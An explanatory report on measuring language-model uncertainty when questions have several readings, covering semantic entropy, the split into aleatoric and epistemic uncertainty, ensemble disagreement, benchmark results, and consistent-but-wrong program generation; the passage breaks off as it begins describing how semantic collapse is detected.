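# False confidence and false doubt: measuring a language model's uncertainty when a question has several readings

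## What do uncertainty measures read from a model's answers?

Uncertainty quantification for a large language model means giving an answer a number that indicates how far a user should trust it. The wording of an answer is a poor guide to its correctness, because a language model writes fluently whether or not it has the facts. When an answer scores badly, a program can withhold it, look the matter up or pass the question to a person. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) examines another use, in which the score of a small, cheap model helps decide whether a larger one should take over. Many scoring methods put the same question to the model several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence and disagreement as doubt.

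The idea can fail when people can reasonably understand a question in more than one way. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", which does not specify the film. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. Each film gives the question one *reading*, a reasonable interpretation of a question or instruction. An *ambiguous question* has at least two readings that may have different correct answers.

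A model that always names Johansson gets a low uncertainty score, even though its answer is wrong for anyone who means the 1967 film. If the model instead names each actor half the time, its uncertainty score is high, even though each name is right for one of the films. The way researchers compute the scores explains both results.

### Sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Sampling a model ten times means asking it the same question afresh ten times and keeping all the answers.

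The *temperature* sets how random the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ the raw score $z_i$, the probability of drawing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

How much sampled answers disagree depends partly on the sampling temperature. If a model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, those probabilities become about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) got their best uncertainty scores at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures made the answers more accurate but too uniform, and higher ones made them more varied but less accurate.

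A related setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share *p* of the probability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled with *p* at 0.9. When a question is ambiguous, this can exclude an answer entirely. If "Johansson" has probability 0.92 where the name comes up and "Holloway" has 0.08, Holloway never appears at that setting, however many samples one takes.

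People outside the laboratories often cannot adjust any of this. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists a temperature between 0 and 2 and an option to return token probabilities, with a note that support differs for newer reasoning models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that rules out token probabilities for reasoning models, though the same thread includes a report of getting some from GPT-5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should omit temperature and top-p from requests to Claude Fable 5.2, a current Anthropic model. An outside researcher can still ask such a model the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but can do little else.

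### Semantic entropy

Answers are tricky to count because a model can word the same one in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, is high over raw strings even when the model gives the same answer every time in different words. Kuhn and colleagues therefore proposed *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning.

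Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, given the question. Sentence A entails sentence B if B must be true whenever A is. A separate model judges this. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier trained to detect entailment. When they checked it against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues chose to prompt GPT-3.5 instead.

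The rule can be too strict. One question in the 2024 experiments was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the sampled answers were either "1 October 1998" or "1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers fell into two groups and a correct answer got a high uncertainty score.

Write $x$ for the question, $s$ for an answer and $c$ for a group of answers with the same meaning. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

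$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues replace $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples that fall in the group. They found that this "discrete" version performs about as well, and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* still used a closely related measure in October 2026. The arithmetic is short with ten samples and natural logarithms.

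| Split of ten samples | Working | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 9 / 1 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| 5 / 5 | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) | 0.69 |

Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30, the maximum. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping answers by meaning with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings.

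A model can score zero on ten samples and still sometimes give a different answer. If it does so one time in ten, ten samples will miss that answer about 35% of the time. Scores from different papers are also not always comparable. The 2023 paper estimated the entropy by averaging −log *p* over the groups with equal weight, which would give the 9/1 split a score of 1.20. The 2024 paper weights each group by its probability, as the table does.

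### What it was built to detect

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The researchers set aside errors that a model makes every time, for instance because its training data repeated a misconception.

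Semantic entropy did well at predicting wrong answers from the models of its day. Such measures are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2023 semantic entropy reached 0.83 on trivia questions with OPT, a model of 30 billion parameters. Ten samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model got the question wrong, and 1.89 when it got it right. In 2024 the average over 30 combinations of task and model was 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning. The models in the 2024 tests (LLaMA 2, Falcon and an early Mistral) are now several generations old, and the experiments marked answers right or wrong against a dataset's reference answers, which leaves little room for a second reading of the question.

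The errors that Farquhar and colleagues set aside limit semantic entropy in practice. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied the method, with five samples per question, to TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, where it scored 0.58. Wrong answers did have higher entropy on average (0.115 against 0.060), but models repeat popular falsehoods so consistently that the difference was of little use. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that most current measures quantify whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and so miss falsehoods that the model repeats consistently. This is a fair criticism of how people use the scores, but less so of the 2024 paper, which was open about the restriction.

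### The other families

There are many alternatives to semantic entropy. The one that takes the least computation is *sequence probability*, the probability of all the tokens in a single answer multiplied together. Researchers often average the logarithms per token, so that an answer does not look doubtful merely because it is long. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) survey the many refinements in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. An *agreement score* can be as simple as the share of samples that give the most common answer, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). It would be 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 for the splits in the table. *Stated confidence* needs no repeated sampling. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to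 get it, which are asking the model for a number and inferring its confidence from hedging words. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier research that found models overconfident when they state their confidence. *Probes* are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input and predict whether an answer is true. *Ensembles* compare several versions of a model and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing knowledge. Full ensembles take too much computation for large models, so researchers vary something less demanding, such as small add-on modules or the examples in the prompt, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

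The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on TruthfulQA, far above semantic entropy. But probes usually need labelled examples, and Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier of this sort did worse on questions that differed from its training questions.

Sequence probability, agreement scores and semantic entropy are all *answer-based uncertainty measures*, meaning scores computed from a model's answers or their probabilities, without information about how the model interpreted the question. Probes and stated confidence can in principle draw on more than the answers. But some probes are trained to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, to avoid the extra computation of sampling, and these probes have the same flaws as semantic entropy.

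### False confidence and false doubt

Suppose ten samples on the Jungle Book question all name Scarlett Johansson. Semantic entropy is then 0, the lowest possible uncertainty score, but the answer is wrong for someone asking about the 1967 film. This is *false confidence*, a low uncertainty score for an answer that is wrong for some reading or for the intended one.

Suppose that five samples name Johansson and five name Holloway. The score is 0.69, the same as for an even split between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, but here every sample is right about one of the films. This is *false doubt*, a high uncertainty score even though each answer is correct for the reading it addresses. A program that withholds answers with scores above, say, 0.5 would suppress the two good answers and let the misleading one through. It would also let through a 9/1 split, where the single "Holloway" looks like noise.

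Farquhar and colleagues encountered a problem similar to false doubt. When they regenerated sentences from a biography, one sample would describe the person's family and the next the person's profession, and this disagreement had no bearing on whether the facts were right. To fix this, they took each factual claim, generated specific questions that the claim would answer, and sampled answers to those questions.

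Ten identical answers may also reflect a *collapse of readings*, in which repeated samples all adopt one reading and the others never appear. The model may or may not know about the other film. If it does, adding "in the 1967 film" to the question should produce Holloway. Tang and colleagues point out that one model may know both films and another only one, so they distinguish the alternatives that a question admits from those that a particular model knows and can answer. The user gets the same unhelpful answer in either case, but the remedy differs, because asking which film the user means achieves little if the model has an answer for only one of them.

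A *collapse of answers* is a different fault, in which a model is given each reading explicitly but answers them all the same way, although their correct answers differ. For example, a model might answer "Johansson" both when asked about the 1967 film and when asked about the 2016 film. Clearer wording cannot help, because both questions were already clear.

Sometimes the agreement is harmless. "What is the snake called in The Jungle Book?" also doesn't specify which film, but the snake is Kaa in both. This is a *shared answer*, where distinct readings have the same correct answer. Ten samples of "Kaa" correctly score 0.

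Correct answers can also differ when the question is unambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. Four samples of "camel", three of "fennec fox", two of "scorpion" and one of "gecko" would score 1.28, nearly twice the score of the evenly split Jungle Book question, though all four answers are correct. Both cases are examples of *legitimate diversity*, in which answers differ because the question has several readings or several valid answers. But Goloburda and colleagues stress that a system should respond to them differently. It can offer one or several desert animals, but for the Jungle Book question it should probably ask which film the user means. If it has a gap in its knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline.

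These scores mix two kinds of uncertainty that statistics distinguishes. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the spread that belongs to the question itself, because more than one answer is valid. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the gap between the model's answer distribution and the true one, which better knowledge would reduce. Kang and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, meaning that no amount of training data removes it, although a user can remove it by clarifying the question, for example by adding "the 1967 one" when asking about the Jungle Book. The even split over the sotorasib question is epistemic, since only one answer is right. The even split over the Jungle Book is aleatoric, at least if users have each film in mind about equally often. The model that only ever answers Johansson gets a score of zero because its answers have no spread, but its epistemic uncertainty is large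 because the true distribution has a lot of spread.

Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues both mention the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty, but neither group tries to separate them. This matters little for questions with a single correct answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows, both formally and by experiment, that existing measures perform worse on ambiguous questions.

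## Why can the answers alone not separate the two errors?

Sampling a model's answers gives an estimate of the model's own probability distribution, $p$. The model's error also depends on the true distribution, $p^*$, which the samples don't contain. Both distributions assign probabilities to answers grouped by meaning. For the Jungle Book question, $p$ is how often the model names each actor, and $p^*$ is how often each actor is the correct answer. If half the people who ask mean one film and half mean the other, $p^*$ is (0.5, 0.5).

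Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two distributions. This is the average of $-\log p(y)$ when the correct answers $y$ occur as often as $p^*$ implies, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{CE(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad KL(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y) \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

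The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, $p^*$, and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$. These terms formally define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. Training a language model minimises a cross-entropy one token at a time, and Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, similarly split that loss into an irreducible and a reducible part.

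Both terms depend on $p^*$, but semantic entropy, $H(p)$, does not. It can therefore track epistemic uncertainty only if something else limits what $p^*$ can be.

### When only one answer is correct

Most tests of uncertainty measures use questions with a single correct answer, $y^*$. The aleatoric term is then zero, and the epistemic term reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$. A model that gives the correct answer with probability 0.9 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.11, and one that gives it with probability 0.1 has 2.30.

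Under this assumption, high entropy guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. If a model's entropy is high, none of its answers can have a very high probability, and that includes the correct one. Let $\alpha_\delta$ be the largest probability that any answer can have when the entropy is at least $\delta$. Then

$$H(p) \geq \delta \;\Rightarrow\; KL(p^* \,\|\, p) \geq -\log \alpha_\delta$$

With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.69, $\alpha_\delta$ is 0.5, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69. This lower bound is weaker when there are more possible answers. With ten, a model could give the correct answer a probability of 0.865, spread the rest evenly over the other nine and still have an entropy of 0.69, but its epistemic uncertainty would be only 0.145.

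Low entropy does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the model may have put nearly all the probability on a wrong answer. A model with $p$ = (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.06 whichever answer is correct, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0.01 if the first is correct and 4.61 if the second is.

What one can say is that the bad case must be rare if the model is accurate on average. Each confident mistake adds at least 4.61 to the total loss, so a model with a small average loss cannot make many of them. Write $\bar{L}$ for the average loss over all questions and $\gamma_\delta$ for the smallest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$. Tomov and colleagues prove that

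$$P\big(KL \leq -\log\gamma_\delta \,\big|\, H(p) \leq \delta\big) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\log(1-\gamma_\delta)\, P(H(p) \leq \delta)}$$

Suppose that $\gamma_\delta$ is 0.99, the average loss is 0.3, and half of all questions get an entropy this low. Then at least 87% of the confident answers are correct. If only a tenth of questions get such a low entropy, the guaranteed minimum falls to 35%, because a few confident mistakes hardly affect the average loss. We also can't tell from the bound which confident answers are wrong, so it is compatible with the poor results on popular misconceptions.

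### When several answers may be correct

Now drop the assumption of a single correct answer. Take any prediction $p$ over $K$ possible answers, and any score $f(p)$ computed from it. The proof that $f(p)$ cannot determine the epistemic uncertainty is short:

1. Suppose the truth is $p^* = p$. The model's distribution is exactly right, and the KL divergence is 0.
2. Suppose instead that only one answer is correct, and it is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, $p_{\min}$. The KL divergence is then $-\log p_{\min}$.
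3. The $K$ probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most $1/K$. The divergence in step 2 is therefore at least $\log K$.
4. The prediction $p$ is the same in both cases, so $f(p)$ is too.

This applies to semantic entropy, agreement scores and any other formula that uses only $p$. Taking more samples doesn't help either, since it only gives a better estimate of $p$.

The Jungle Book case has two answers, so $\log K$ is 0.69. The table sets two predictions against two possible truths.

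| Model's answers $p$ | Entropy $H(p)$ | Truth $p^*$ | Aleatoric $H(p^*)$ | Epistemic $KL(p^* \,\|\, p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The last figure is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or −0.342 + 1.956.

The top row corresponds to the even split on the sotorasib question, and the row below it shows false doubt. These two rows have the same total uncertainty, 0.69, and differ only in how it divides. The bottom row shows false confidence.

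Entropy ranks the undecided model as more uncertain than the confident one. This ranking matches their epistemic uncertainty when one answer is correct (0.69 for the undecided model and 0.01 for the confident one), but reverses it when the truth is an even split (0 for the undecided model and 1.61 for the confident one).

Tomov and colleagues add that the problem comes more from not knowing how ambiguous a question is than from the ambiguity itself. If we knew that $K$ answers were equally likely to be correct, we could calculate the epistemic uncertainty exactly from $p$, and low entropy would be a reliable sign of error. In practice, we rarely know this. The proof does not cover methods that collect information about the readings as well as the answers, and some later work avoids its conclusion this way.

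The proof also covers only a single question and makes no assumption about which answers are correct. Entropy could still be useful over a large set of questions if most of them had one correct answer. Experiments are needed to measure how much usefulness it loses on realistic questions.

### Why an ensemble does not settle it

Comparing several models looks like a way out, because it brings in more than one model's answers. The usual score is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction $\bar{p}$ minus the average entropy of their separate predictions:

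$$MI = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s)$$

The score is high when each model is sure of its answer but the models disagree. It cannot exceed $H(\bar{p})$, the entropy of the models' average prediction, so a high score implies high entropy. When only one answer is correct, the guarantee about high entropy therefore also applies to a high score.

With several correct answers, the guarantee fails for the same reason as before. Suppose one model gives Johansson a probability of 0.99 and another gives Holloway 0.99. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.06, or about 0.64, close to the maximum for two answers. But if people mean each film equally often, the average is exactly right. The truth could equal the average whatever the models predict. If both models give Johansson 0.99 and people still mean each film equally often, the mutual information is 0,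 while the epistemic uncertainty of the average is 1.61.

This result is about the averaged prediction, but most people use one model at a time. In the first example, each model on its own has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.61, so the disagreement does reflect a real error. To make this precise, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine the models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling. The average error of the separate models then equals the disagreement between them (the "visible" part) plus the error of the combined prediction (the "invisible" part). The disagreement does not depend on the truth. In the example it is 1.61, which is all of the separate models' error.

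So strong disagreement measured in this way shows that the models are wrong on average, even when a question is ambiguous. An ensemble can therefore expose false confidence when its models have settled on different films. But agreement does not show that the models are right. If they have all learned to answer about the 2016 film, the ensemble cannot detect any of the error.

There is some evidence that disagreement between models detects real errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models and found that, as models grow, the error that disagreement misses shrinks faster than the disagreement itself, so disagreement appears to capture a larger share of the error. In the larger models, disagreement was also better than a single model's entropy at ranking passages by estimated reducible loss. However, the study measured next-token prediction, not whole answers grouped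 by meaning, and its estimate of the irreducible loss is quite uncertain. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a single model's answers were highly consistent, disagreement across models was greater if those answers were wrong.

The lower-compute ensembles that researchers use for large models are less informative. According to the curve that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, models that share the first half of their training have about 63% less disagreement than models trained separately. Models that differ only in small add-on modules had even less.

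### How badly the measures do in practice

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed the true probabilities of the answers, $p^*$, for each question. They started from MAQA and AmbigQA, two existing datasets with more than one valid answer per question, and called their own versions MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They estimated $p^*$ from how often English Wikipedia states each fact.

A language model first rewrote each question to request exactly one answer, for example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?". The same model picked out a keyword, and the researchers searched about 65 million Wikipedia passages for those containing both the keyword and a candidate answer. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, then checked that each passage stated the fact, because a passage can contain both terms without doing so. For example, a passage saying that Steve Jobs was the chief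 executive of Apple doesn't say that he founded it. For the fire triangle, the search found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so $p^*$ is (0.35, 0.36, 0.29). For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", Elsa had 188 and Anna 91, which gives (0.67, 0.33). After dropping questions where at least one valid answer had no passages, the researchers had 468 questions in MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*. The average entropy of $p^*$ is 1.11 in MAQA\* and 0.64 in AmbigQA\*.

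The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each as a base model and as an "instruct" model, which is further trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 30 times. If a model never gave one of the valid answers, they set that answer's probability to 0.01 to keep the KL divergence finite. If the true probabilities were equal, a model that only named Johansson would therefore have an epistemic uncertainty of about 1.61, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

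The score for each uncertainty measure is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher value on that measure also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with single reference answers, served as the unambiguous comparison. The ranges below cover either the six models or the two ensembles, one of base models and one of instruct models.

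| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probes | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting is the only one of these methods designed for questions with several valid answers. It adds a candidate answer to the prompt and checks whether this changes the model's response, on the theory that the added answer has little effect when the model has good knowledge. It did little better than the other methods. The proof does not cover probes, which use the model's internal activations, so the evidence about them is purely experimental.

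Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random, which is fair for MAQA\*, and almost exactly true for the ensembles there, but too strong for AmbigQA\*, where semantic entropy reached 0.67 with one model. When the researchers tested only whether the measures could separate questions with high epistemic uncertainty from those with low, semantic entropy scored up to 0.78 on AmbigQA\* with Gemma 3 12B, against 0.58 at most on MAQA\*. They attribute the gap to the many AmbigQA\* questions whose true distribution has almost no spread and which are therefore nearly unambiguous.

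The measures perform steadily worse as the entropy of the true answer distribution rises. On the most ambiguous questions, many of them do worse than guessing, so a higher uncertainty score goes with *lower* epistemic uncertainty. Because of this reversal, also shown in the table of four cases, no single threshold for withholding answers could suit both ordinary trivia and highly ambiguous questions.

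Model size also had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. The researchers suggest that a small model often lacks the answer and produces scattered guesses, so its high entropy reflects missing knowledge. A larger model has learned more of the valid answers, so its entropy may reflect only that there are several. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the worsening trend on MAQA\* matters more than the individual scores.

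The instruct models, which are the versions people talk to, showed widespread false confidence. Their entropy was close to zero on most questions in both datasets, even where several answers were valid, and their epistemic uncertainty was higher on average than that of the base models.

### Is Wikipedia a fair source of true probabilities?

Tomov and colleagues treat the number of Wikipedia passages mentioning a fact as the truth. One objection is that frequency does not measure correctness: Wikipedia has twice as many passages for Elsa as for Anna, but that does not make Elsa twice as correct. They reply that a model learns from text, so an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. They concede that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution.

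Counts from two other collections of text, RedPajama and The Pile, gave similar distributions and scores to those from Wikipedia. With Gemma 3 12B on MAQA\*, semantic entropy scored 0.55 using Wikipedia, 0.55 using RedPajama and 0.53 using The Pile. Another check allowed for error in the counts by treating $p^*$ as uncertain, and the score fell to 0.50 at the most cautious setting. This check is weaker support than it looks, because uncertainty in $p^*$ makes it harder for any measure to rank questions correctly, so even a good measure's score would be expected to fall.

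The results for different model sizes count against noise in the estimated truth as the explanation for the poor scores, even though TriviaQA has no such noise. Semantic entropy scored 0.69 on MAQA\* with the smallest Gemma model and 0.52 with the largest, using the same kind of estimated truths. The estimates must therefore be good enough for a measure to do reasonably well against them. The proof also doesn't depend on Wikipedia.

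Another way to avoid corpus counts is to check only whether each answer is correct. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) did this with the original AmbigQA and found that uncertainty measures predict errors less well on ambiguous questions than on unambiguous ones. Its results are much less bleak. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, a predictor trained on the semantic entropy of Qwen3-14B scored 0.42 on AmbigQA and 0.64 on TriviaQA, although iterative prompting scored 0.01 on AmbigQA.

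The result is milder partly because they counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the valid reference answers. A model that always named Johansson would be right every time. Their test can therefore detect false doubt, but much of what this report calls false confidence counts as success. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also put the share of ambiguous questions in TriviaQA at about 16%. If that is right, some of the questions in Tomov and colleagues' unambiguous comparison were ambiguous, and removing them would probably have sharpened the contrast.

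*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original dataset of that name, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that methods based on entropy and consistency still estimate a model's uncertainty effectively when questions have several valid answers. But as Tomov and colleagues point out, the models in that work had to list all the valid answers at once. If a model lists heat, fuel and oxygen every time, its samples are consistent even though the question has several valid answers. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that part of the problem comes from asking for a single answer.

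In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid having to estimate the true probabilities by inventing small worlds and writing the rules themselves. In one of these worlds, a model reads a memo about a company and has to say how likely the company is to default on its debts. The memo leaves out some of the facts that decide the outcome, but the researchers know how often each combination of hidden facts occurs, so they can calculate the exact probability of default given the memo, which is 0.123 in one case. This removes the objection about corpus counts, but the question has only one reading, and the uncertainty comes from the missing facts. They also score the probabilities that models report, rather than measuring the spread of sampled answers.

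### From several answers to several readings

The other objection is about scope, because Tomov and colleagues say they study ambiguity "inherent to the answer itself", which more precise wording would not remove. The question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" is already clear and has three correct answers. The Jungle Book question, however, has only one correct answer once it names the film.

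The proof carries over without any change, because it doesn't matter why the truth is spread out. If $i$ stands for a reading of the question $x$, the true distribution is an average over readings:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\; p^*(y \mid x, i)$$

Here $P(i \mid x)$ is the share of people who mean reading $i$ when they ask question $x$. If 80% of those who ask about the snake's voice mean the 2016 film, $p^*$ is 0.8 for Johansson and 0.2 for Holloway. The formula also covers questions whose readings share an answer, such as a question about the snake's name. Under both readings, all the probability is on Kaa, so $p^*$ has no spread and the reassuring results for a single correct answer hold.

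Those results also hold again once somebody specifies the reading. If the question names the 1967 film, only Holloway is correct, and a model that splits its answers evenly between the two actors really is uncertain about the facts. Specifying the reading doesn't help when a question has three correct answers under its only reading.

The usual interpretation of the epistemic term fits ambiguous questions less well. A model that matches $p^*$ perfectly on both the fire triangle and Jungle Book questions has zero epistemic uncertainty on each. It gives everybody a correct answer about the fire triangle, but on the Jungle Book question, where $p^*$ is evenly split, it gives the wrong actor half the time to people who each had one film in mind. Some doubt about any single answer to the Jungle Book question is therefore reasonable, because the question is missing a detail, not because the model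 lacks knowledge.

Conversely, a model that always answers "Elsa" when asked for one princess in Frozen is never wrong, but the method used for AmbigQA\* would give it an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.89 because it never mentions Anna. That omission is harmless, but when a question could refer to several films, leaving one out misleads everyone who meant it. So whether an evaluation should compare answers with a true distribution is a separate question from whether entropy can estimate the distance between them.

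The experimental scores need similar care. MAQA\* is the purer test of questions with several valid answers, and AmbigQA\* is closer to questions with several readings. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give an example from the original AmbigQA, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where the answer could be dyslexia or an anagram. Tang and colleagues, who include three of the four people who wrote *The Illusion of Certainty*, use the same dataset in later work on clarifications, where they match each valid answer to the rewordings of the question that single it out. But when the questions were rewritten for AmbigQA\*, at least some became requests for one item from a list, as with the Frozen princesses, so AmbigQA\* contains both kinds of question.

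For questions with several readings, the range of 0.57 to 0.67 for semantic entropy on AmbigQA\* is therefore a rough guide, but a better one than the near-random scores on MAQA\*. Corpus counts are also harder to defend here. They may reflect which facts a model has seen most often, but the number of Wikipedia passages about Sterling Holloway's role is poor evidence of how many people mean the 1967 film when they ask.

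## How often does an ambiguous task get one consistent answer?

Measuring false confidence on factual questions depends on two unreliable steps. Another model has to judge which answers have the same meaning, and somebody has to estimate how often people mean each reading. The first step is much more reliable for computer programs, because anyone can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Programming benchmarks also come with tests that define the behaviour the benchmark makers wanted. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses these comparisons and tests to measure how often a model's programs all behave the same way, and are all wrong, when the task description leaves something unspecified.

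One of their examples is task 294 from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The model must write a function that finds the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, one that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The description does not define "maximum" for such a list. For [3, 7.5, "cat"], the largest whole number is 3, the largest number of any kind is 7.5, and the last string in alphabetical order is "cat". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind. In the tests, the correct answer is the largest whole number, so all the programs were wrong even though they agreed perfectly.

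### Tools that wait for disagreement

Such cases matter because some tools use disagreement between programs to decide whether a task is ambiguous. In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) assume that programs written for the same request will behave alike if the request is clear and differently if it is not. Their tool gets some test inputs from a model and makes many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It then samples several programs and runs them on these inputs. If any outputs differ, the model compares the programs and writes a question about the difference, and the user's answer is added to the task description. If all the outputs match, the user gets no question. In effect, the tool calls a task ambiguous whenever semantic entropy, computed over program behaviour, is above zero.

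In a trial with ten participants, the tool raised GPT-4's success rate on a cleaned version of MBPP from 71% to 81%. But it could miss an ambiguity that the model always resolves the same way. Mu and colleagues introduce the problem with the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which does not specify ascending or descending order. A model that sorts in ascending order every time, as most models probably would, would never trigger a clarifying question.

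Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, found an ambiguous programming task that got one consistent answer. The task was to delete "repeating" connections in a network, which could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. All 20 programs they sampled from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy, even though an example in the task description showed the other reading.

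SpecFix caught this because it also checks what share of the description's own examples the programs get right, which here was zero. After SpecFix added a sentence telling the model to keep only connections that appear exactly once, DeepSeek-V3 got the task right every time. Across two benchmarks and three models, SpecFix raised the success rate by 4.3 percentage points. But the example check only works if the description includes examples, and a one-line request may not include any.

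### Counting collapses

Richter and Papadakis treat two programs $P$ and $P'$ as equivalent if they return the same output for every input in a test set $T$:

$$P \equiv_T P' \quad\text{if}\quad P(x) = P'(x) \text{ for all } x \in T$$

Equivalent programs form a cluster. *Semantic collapse* occurs when a description has several readings but all the sampled programs fall into one cluster. It is *benign* if the programs match the intended program and *detrimental* if they do not. The samples alone are not enough to tell which kind has occurred.

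A benign collapse differs from a shared answer, which gives every user what they need. If a model always sorts in ascending order, the collapse is benign for a user who wanted that, but the next user may want descending order. Detrimental collapse is a form of false confidence.

The procedure for detecting collapse is simple:

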